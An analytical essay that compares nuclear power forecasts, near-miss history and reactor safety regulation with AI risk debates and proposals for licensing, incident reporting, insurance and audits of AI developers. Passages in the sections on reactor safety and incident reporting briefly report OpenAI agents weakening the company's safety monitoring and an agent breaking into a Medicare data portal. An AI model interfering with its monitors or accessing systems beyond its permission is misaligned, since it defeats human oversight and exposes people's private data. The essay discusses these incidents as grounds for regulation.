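The AEC's forecasts got worse as the industry grew. Its 1962 projection for 1980 was a little too low. The same report suggested that reactors might supply up to two-thirds of American electricity by 2000, although the AEC itself called this optimistic, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986). Orders then boomed, and the AEC kept raising its long-range projections, as *Resources* magazine remarked in a review of 1967. But the AEC was extrapolating from subsidised sales. According to Pope's *The Unkept Promise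 of Nuclear Power*, manufacturers had started the boom by selling complete plants at fixed prices, knowing they would make no profit.

At the end of March 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1974) counted 44 licensed reactors, 54 under construction and 109 on order. Together they would have given the country 198 gigawatts, less than a quarter of the AEC's lowest forecast for 2000. By September, utilities had postponed 70 of the reactors they had ordered and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Even so, before the Three Mile Island accident the government expected 340 gigawatts by 2000, according to *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a 1979 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

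Slower growth in demand explains part of the error. Pope reports that growth in electricity use fell from over 7 percent a year to about 4 percent in the 1970s. From 1972 to 2000, demand would have grown 6.6-fold at 7 percent a year but only threefold at 4 percent. Correcting for this alone would cut the AEC's lowest figure from 825 gigawatts to about 375, still nearly four times too high. Most of the remaining error came from construction costs and delays.

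Opposition to nuclear power explains little of the shortfall. Regulators granted 23 construction permits in 1974 and two in 1979, and Pope concludes that the industry had stalled before Three Mile Island. Bad luck contributed, since the 1973 oil crisis pushed up prices and interest rates, but the main explanation is that the forecasts were poor. The IAEA observed in 1975 that the outlook for nuclear power had come to depend on "the optimism of the forecaster" and on the date of the forecast.

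### Why the bomb spread slowly

Forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons are harder to judge, because governments were trying to prevent that spread. In a since-declassified document from June 1963, American intelligence analysts estimated that about eight more countries had the means to build nuclear weapons within ten years. If all of them had done so, there would have been about twelve nuclear powers. Kennedy's figure of 15 or 20 was therefore probably too high even as a worst case.

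The analysts also recognised that most of these countries had not decided to build a bomb, and most never built one. Historians count roughly thirty countries that at least explored the possibility and ten that succeeded, including South Africa. Some of the others had no strong reason to continue, which counts against the forecast. But the United States saw a particular danger in South Korea's and Taiwan's efforts and pressed both to stop, which they did. These cases are about the clearest evidence that prevention worked.

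Kennedy's own remedy deserves less credit. He wanted a complete test ban, and his disarmament programme, which the Carnegie Endowment (2003) reproduces, also called for an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. He got only a partial test ban. China and France refused to sign it, India signed and tested underground in 1974, and Israel acquired the bomb without any confirmed test. A country can build a simple uranium bomb without testing the design, as the United States did with the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. If warnings like Kennedy's helped, it was probably by making the US government take the problem seriously, which later led to the NPT and to pressure on allies.

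The failure of the energy forecasts may also have helped, by luck, to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A thousand American reactors, and a similar boom abroad, would have put much more plutonium and expertise into circulation. In the 1960s and 1970s planners expected uranium to run short, so they wanted breeder reactors, which produce plutonium as fuel. Pope notes that the United States, France and others have largely abandoned them. Cancelling reactors probably made the bomb easier to contain, though that was not the main reason for cancelling them.

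The spread of nuclear weapons that Kennedy warned about could still happen, later than he predicted. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, considers the NPT and the taboo against using nuclear weapons intact but other parts of the nuclear order weaker, and warns that the treaty's collapse could lead to a cascade of new nuclear states.

### Why no bomb has gone off

Snow's forecast failed less completely than it seems. He made it conditional on there being no test agreement, and governments signed a partial one in 1963. Some bombs also did go off within his ten years, in a narrow sense. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and the conventional explosives in several of the bombs detonated, scattering plutonium. There was no nuclear explosion because engineers had taken the risk of accidents seriously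 and arranged the explosives so that setting them off at one point would not start a chain reaction.

Engineering explains much less about war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American crews dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the exhausted captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him down. Soviet troops in Cuba also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that American officials didn't know about while they were considering an invasion.

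On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. That November a NATO exercise, Able Archer, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons while Soviet-American relations were very bad. An American intelligence review from 1990, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Some historians who have used eastern European archives doubt that Soviet leaders feared an attack.

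These incidents are evidence that nuclear war was at times a serious possibility. How much luck they involved depends on what would have happened if someone else had been on duty. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for radar to confirm the attack. There were fewer checks on the submarine. If there have been ten such incidents and each had a 10 percent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all ten was 35 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it was 90 percent. Nobody can observe how likely each incident was to end in war, so people who have studied the same incidents still disagree about whether the system was fragile or robust.

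The evidence that warnings helped prevent disaster is mixed. The superpowers set up their hotline because of the Cuban crisis, and years of earlier speeches seem not to have been enough. Loud warnings also failed to prevent the scares of 1983, though they may have helped build support for the arms agreements that came later. Humphrey (1982) quoted Lord Mountbatten, a former head of the British armed forces, on the world "rushing headlong towards a precipice", and noted that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had set its Doomsday Clock at four minutes to midnight.

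### The arithmetic of survival

Simple arithmetic shows how much we can learn from the absence of a nuclear war since August 1945. If the chance of war is p each year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)⁸¹.

| Chance of war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Anyone who thought the risk of nuclear war averaged 10 percent a year was almost certainly wrong. Snow was almost certainly wrong too. He was certain of an explosion within ten years, and if that means a 99 percent chance, the risk would have to be about 37 percent a year. But a risk of 1 percent a year fits the record quite well, and it would still be alarming, because it gives a 63 percent chance of nuclear war over the next century.

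Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. After 81 years without one, they should consider 0.1 percent about twice as likely as 1 percent and almost rule out 10 percent. This is useful, but it still leaves the risk uncertain by a factor of ten.

The formula assumes the same risk every year, which can't be right. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. If it was one in three in 1962 and half a percent in every other year, the chance of getting through all 81 years was 45 percent, almost the same as with a steady 1 percent a year. A long peace is therefore compatible with a very high risk during one short crisis.

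Another objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would find no such war on record, however high the risk had been. The objection is strong for events that cause extinction but much weaker for nuclear war, which would probably have left many people alive to record it.

We can estimate how much survivorship matters by assuming that a nuclear war would have left only a tenth as many people able to look back on the record. If we weight each possible history by the number of such people, 89 percent of them would see a record with no nuclear war if the yearly risk was 1 percent, and 0.2 percent would if it was 10 percent. The highest risk estimates still look wrong, but the weighting weakens the evidence against moderate ones. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of weighting is correct.

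### What the two sides of the AI debate take from this

Sceptics about AI risk can point out that eminent people overpredicted nuclear doom, some with complete confidence. They make similar arguments from AI's history. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, described a common view that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so we should discount what they say now. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*, argues from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists.

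The nuclear record supports part of this. It gives good reason to distrust anyone who claims that catastrophe is certain by a particular date, or that only one political remedy can prevent it. Russell thought there were fewer alternatives to ruin than there were. But if a catastrophe doesn't happen by the predicted date, that is only weak evidence that the danger never existed, and a wrong forecast about radiologists' jobs is even weaker evidence about the risk of losing control of AI.

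People who worry about AI reply that the nuclear warnings worked. This is partly true, but the argument becomes impossible to refute if it counts both a disaster and the absence of one as support for the warnings. To avoid this, they need to show that somebody acted on the warning and that the action changed the result. They can show this for the pressure on Taiwan and South Korea and for the design of the bombs that crashed at Palomares, but not for world government, which Russell considered essential and which nobody created.

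Luck is the least comfortable explanation for both sceptics and campaigners, because a lucky escape doesn't prove safety and can't be counted on to happen again. Petrov also had minutes to doubt a computer's warning, and an operator may not have that time if AI systems act faster than people can check them.

Unlike the AEC's forecasts, recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematics problem as hard as the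 Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for one very hard mathematics test was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent, but forecasts for a cybersecurity test were 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP so far.

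Todd attributes part of his error to doubting that a recent acceleration would last, which led him to forecast a trend halfway between the recent one and the older, slower one. The AEC made the opposite mistake by assuming that a boom in reactor orders would continue. Forecasters have to ask what is driving a trend, because neither trusting it nor discounting it is safe as a general rule. The two cases also differ because AI developers can improve a test score without needing anyone to commit to a ten-year power station project.

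Todd's results are about what AI can do and how much money it earns, and they don't show whether people are underestimating the risk of catastrophe. Snow was broadly right about what states could do. He said that a dozen or more could equip themselves with nuclear weapons in about six years, which was close to what American intelligence thought. But he was wrong to assume that many of them would and that some of the weapons would explode. Still, faster progress leaves less time to prepare for what AI makes possible, so a forecaster who expects a capability thirty years too late will probably be late with the precautions as well.

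## The operating record of nuclear reactors as a guide to AI safety regulation

By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of just over 20,000 years, and five of them had melted down.

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run their laboratories like nuclear plants. He thinks OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer works (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wants redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers.

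Gibbons lists safety as one of three parts of the nuclear analogy that analysts have neglected. Safety may be the most useful of the three, because a government can copy a reactor rule without a rival's consent.

### How reactor regulation works

An American company has to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a nuclear plant is safe before getting a licence to run it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the same burden of proof on AI developers. It cites the requirement that a reactor design's expected rate of core damage be less than once in 10,000 years.

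Companies make their case in two ways, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe. In a deterministic analysis, engineers assume a particular accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, and add the worst single failure of a safety system. The plant passes if its emergency cooling still protects the core, however unlikely the accident is. Probabilistic risk assessment covers thousands of possible accidents and estimates how likely each one is:

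1. List the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs.
2. Work out which safety systems would have to fail before the core melted.
3. Estimate each system's chance of failing from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and switches, and from how often people make mistakes.
4. Multiply the numbers along each path to a melted core, then add up the paths.

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence of failures adds one meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years.

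Reactors also have several layers of protection. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and in most designs a thick containment building surrounds the vessel. Backup pumps have their own power supplies.

Operators must report safety problems to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, even if nobody was hurt. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives the example of a Connecticut plant whose secondary containment was out of action for eight hours in 2024. The operator had to report this although nothing suggested that the core would melt. American operators also inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979.

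### The 1975 estimate and the five melted reactors

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first to apply probabilistic risk assessment systematically to reactors. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the world would have had about one core melt by now. Instead, cores melted in one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

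| What is counted | Reactor-years | Number | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors, worldwide | About 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Accidents with a melt, worldwide | About 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| Melted reactors, United States | About 5,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |

The five melts weren't independent evidence against Rasmussen's estimate, because the same tsunami caused three of them. His team also studied only two American plants, as stand-ins for about a hundred similar ones, and gave little attention to earthquakes and floods. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with quite different physics. On the other hand, the count leaves out some earlier partial melts, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966. The estimate was therefore too optimistic for the world's reactors overall, but it could still be right for the plants it described.

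A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis had reached a similar conclusion in 1978. It approved of the method but could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, and it thought the study greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Some later researchers estimated the risk from past accidents instead. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, counted four meltdowns at Chernobyl and Fukushima in 14,500 reactor-years, or about one per 3,600, which they rounded to one per 5,000. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a larger set of incidents and estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150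 years. Neither method requires a list of everything that can go wrong, but both estimate the risk of today's reactors partly from the failures of older ones.

### What the calculations missed

Rasmussen's team did consider human error, and concluded that small leaks were a bigger danger than the huge pipe breaks regulators had focused on. Three Mile Island bore this out. A fault in a secondary cooling circuit made the reactor shut down, and a relief valve then failed to close. As the magazine Reason recounts, the operators couldn't diagnose the problem under pressure. A light on their panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and they took this to mean it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The team's 1975 study had estimated how often people would forget a step, but it had no good way to estimate how often they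 would misunderstand the situation and choose the wrong action as a result.

Another weakness was common causes, single events that disable several safeguards. Suppose that in an emergency each of two backup generators has a 1 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one emergency in 10,000. But if one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables both generators, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 900. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the power lines and a tsunami then flooded nearly all the backup generators. In a smaller accident in 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that served several safety systems.

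People in the industry had some warning before each of the three big accidents.

| Accident | Earlier warning | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A similar valve stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there also cut the cooling | INPO, at least two NRC inspectors based at every plant, better training, wider use of probabilistic methods |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A 1983 test in Soviet Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power | Safer rods and fuel in reactors of that type, peer inspections worldwide |
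| Fukushima, 2011 | In 2008 the owner calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences | A new Japanese regulator, stronger flood defences, portable pumps and generators |

Reporting a near miss therefore isn't enough if the report never reaches the people who could act on it, or if they ignore it.

The reforms probably helped, though there have been too few core melts to prove it from the melts alone. The only American one happened in roughly the first 500 of the country's 5,000 reactor-years. If the risk had never changed, it would have had about a 10 percent chance of happening that early.

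### What AI lacks

Several groups have proposed reactor-style rules for AI. Whether the rules would work depends on whether AI has what each of them needs.

| Element | What it needs | Whether AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before operation | A system that regulators can examine before it does harm | Partly, since developers can test before release but can't fully predict what training will produce |
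| Burden of proof on the developer | An agreed limit on risk and evidence that can meet it | Not yet |
| Independent layers | Safeguards that don't fail together | Partly |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Known failure modes, component failure rates, a stable design | Mostly not for models, more so for the equipment around them |
| Incident reporting | A clear definition of an incident | Yes, if regulators write one |
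| Inspection by peers | Companies that suffer from each other's accidents and can share information | Partly |
| Pooled liability | Insurers who can judge the risk | Not yet |

Probabilistic risk assessment is the hardest nuclear safety practice to transfer to AI. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but an AI model has no comparable parts with separate jobs. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to list. They also object that most published work measures what a model can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate.

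Some researchers use expert judgement where they lack data. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity specialists looked at tasks a model could solve and estimated how likely attackers using that model would be to complete one step of an attack. Nuclear engineers also use expert judgement, but they can check much of it against decades of equipment records.

The method looks more promising for the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on what an agent can access and software that monitors it. Developers can measure how often each safeguard fails, but they can't simply multiply the rates to get the chance that all of them fail together, because a monitor built from the same model as the agent may miss the same problems. Unlike a reactor pump, the agent may also try to interfere with the monitor, as OpenAI's agents did when they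 weakened the company's safety monitoring.

AI designs also change too fast to accumulate a long operating record. According to the venture capital firm a16z, American reactors are about 40 years old on average, while AI companies replace their models within months. Millions of people can use a new model in its first week, which quickly reveals common failures but provides little evidence about rare ones.

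Wasil and colleagues suggest limits that a developer would have to meet, such as a one in 100,000 risk of widespread loss of control and a one in 1,000 risk of a severe economic shock. The numbers are only illustrations, and much remains to be settled. For example, the NRC's limit is a rate per year of operation, but theirs don't specify a period, so a company could meet the limit for each model and still exceed it over ten models.

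Testing can't easily establish such small risks either. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need about 300,000 tests with no failures. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in tests as it does in real use. Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its behaviour. In 2024 they found no interpretability research (work on what happens inside a model) that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

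Belfield would start earlier, by requiring a safety case before a large training run and perhaps official approval later on. This is closer to nuclear practice, in which regulators examine a plant before anyone builds it. But unlike reactor designers, who can calculate how much power a reactor will produce, AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so a regulator would need to check again before release.

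Judge and colleagues are more confident in a 2025 study summarised by Hatz. They recommend a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise, monitoring throughout a system's life and, where feasible, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification). They recognise that AI's opacity and unclear safety goals make this harder than regulating reactors. Formal verification is useful only if "safe" can be defined precisely enough for a proof.

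The National Interest (2025) also calls for a central regime, but one that encourages industry, and cites the early atomic age as its model. The precedent is awkward because Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely over critics' concern that promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating it.

### Reporting incidents and inspecting competitors

Incident reporting needs much less knowledge of how a model works. Ortega proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, explaining why the model won't, for example, help a novice attack a power grid. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate and order every relevant developer to fix the problem.

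This is clearer than an OECD definition that asks staff to judge whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. Ortega acknowledges one obvious loophole. A company that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report, so the agency would have to review the documents first. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would miss failures during internal testing, including those Robinson cited on leaving OpenAI.

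An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A 24-hour reporting rule could have helped, though how much depends on when OpenAI noticed the breach.

Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are hostages of one another and should regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. That industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), seems to have had real power. Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that INPO once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by sending its ignored warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

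But most American utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by telling each other how to run a plant safely. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a company that shares advice on controlling its model may reveal how it built it. Trout also attributes INPO's success partly to the constant threat of government action, so self-regulation would probably work best alongside a strong regulator.

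### Liability and insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American reactor owners pay after an accident. Each large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, every owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage above that total. The pool gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

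Trout wants a similar system for AI disasters, with liability that is:

- **strict**, so victims need not prove that the developer was careless;
- **exclusive**, so the developer pays and not its suppliers or customers;
- **limited**, so insurers know the most they could lose.

Insurance would be compulsory. Trout argues that a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that amount does little to deter it, whereas it is certain to pay a premium every year. The companies that most underestimate the danger are also likely to move fastest, and an insurer could correct their optimism. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and Trout expects AI insurers to carry out inspections too, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

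The main difficulty is pricing the insurance. Trout admits that insurers would have too little accident data and would need models of how disasters happen, which do not exist for AI. That need not rule out insurance, because insurers had hardly any accident data on reactors in 1957 either. But they offered only $60 million of cover at first, and the government added $500 million.

A liability cap also leaves others to bear the largest losses. Compensation for Fukushima has passed 11 trillion yen, roughly $70 billion, more than four times the American pool. The European arrangements that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes guarantee even less, with minimum tiers of €700 million, €500 million and €300 million. The cap in Trout's proposed AI system could be much higher, because his doubts that a higher cap would lead to more care apply only well above about $200 billion.

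*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel for AI liability among the industries it examines. The parallel is weaker for models with published weights. A reactor owner controls the plant that causes the damage, but a developer can't supervise strangers who have modified its model. If only the developer were liable, the people who removed the safeguards would pay nothing.

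### The audits due by the end of 2026

The closest equivalent to reactor inspection for American AI companies is a voluntary promise to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do both by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

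Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, complains that the underlying White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no effective enforcement. The NRC can shut down a reactor, but an auditor paid by the company can at most refuse to approve the company's controls. Such audits could still create a record of problems that executives would later find hard to ignore. Hatz reports proposals for a stronger arrangement, in which private auditors check governance and security under public supervision while a public body tests the most dangerous abilities itself.

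Companies sometimes stop a release without being ordered to. Constantin notes that OpenAI shelved a new model after it failed the company's own safety tests. A licensing system would make that decision depend less on who runs the company and how far ahead its competitors are.

### Whether strict rules cost lives

The main objection to copying reactor regulation is that it made nuclear power too expensive, so people burned coal instead and died from the smoke. The health part of this argument is strong. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by 2009. Building more reactors could have prevented more deaths.

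It is less clear that regulation stopped new reactors from being built. American construction costs rose several-fold from the late 1960s, while South Korea's fell by about half over a similar period, according to *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). That suggests high costs aren't inevitable, but South Korea also built standard designs one after another with experienced teams. South Korea is also an imperfect model of safety, since investigators found in 2012 that suppliers had forged quality certificates for reactor parts.

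Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) examined American construction costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. Indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some of the supervision was a response to regulation, so regulators share responsibility for the higher costs, but the figures suggest that poor management may also explain a good deal of the increase.

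Recent projects support the same conclusion. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, after construction began with an unfinished design and the main contractor went bankrupt. According to Breakthrough Journal, China completed the same model at costs the West is unlikely to match. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates had also hurt the industry before Three Mile Island.

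Accidents closed reactors too. CNAS notes that after Fukushima, Germany shut all 17 of its reactors and came to depend more on Russian fossil fuels. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in 2019 that the German closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution. The objection can therefore also support regulation, because rules that prevent an accident can prevent the closures that follow it. In 1976 the reactor pioneer Alvin Weinberg admitted that public acceptance was the question the industry had "missed rather badly" (quoted in Gruber 2026).

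For AI, the harm done by strict rules depends on what people would use instead. Delaying a model that finds new medicines could lead to deaths, and rules that bind only careful companies could send customers to careless ones. A few months of testing for the largest models would be a much smaller burden than the decade or more a reactor can take, but it could still matter to a company whose lead lasts only a few months.

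AI's demand for electricity is now putting pressure on reactor rules. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that attempts to fast-track new nuclear plants for data centres raise serious safety concerns. Weaker safety reviews might not save much time, since a16z, which favours building more reactors, thinks their success depends more on project management, financing and policy than on advances in engineering or safety.
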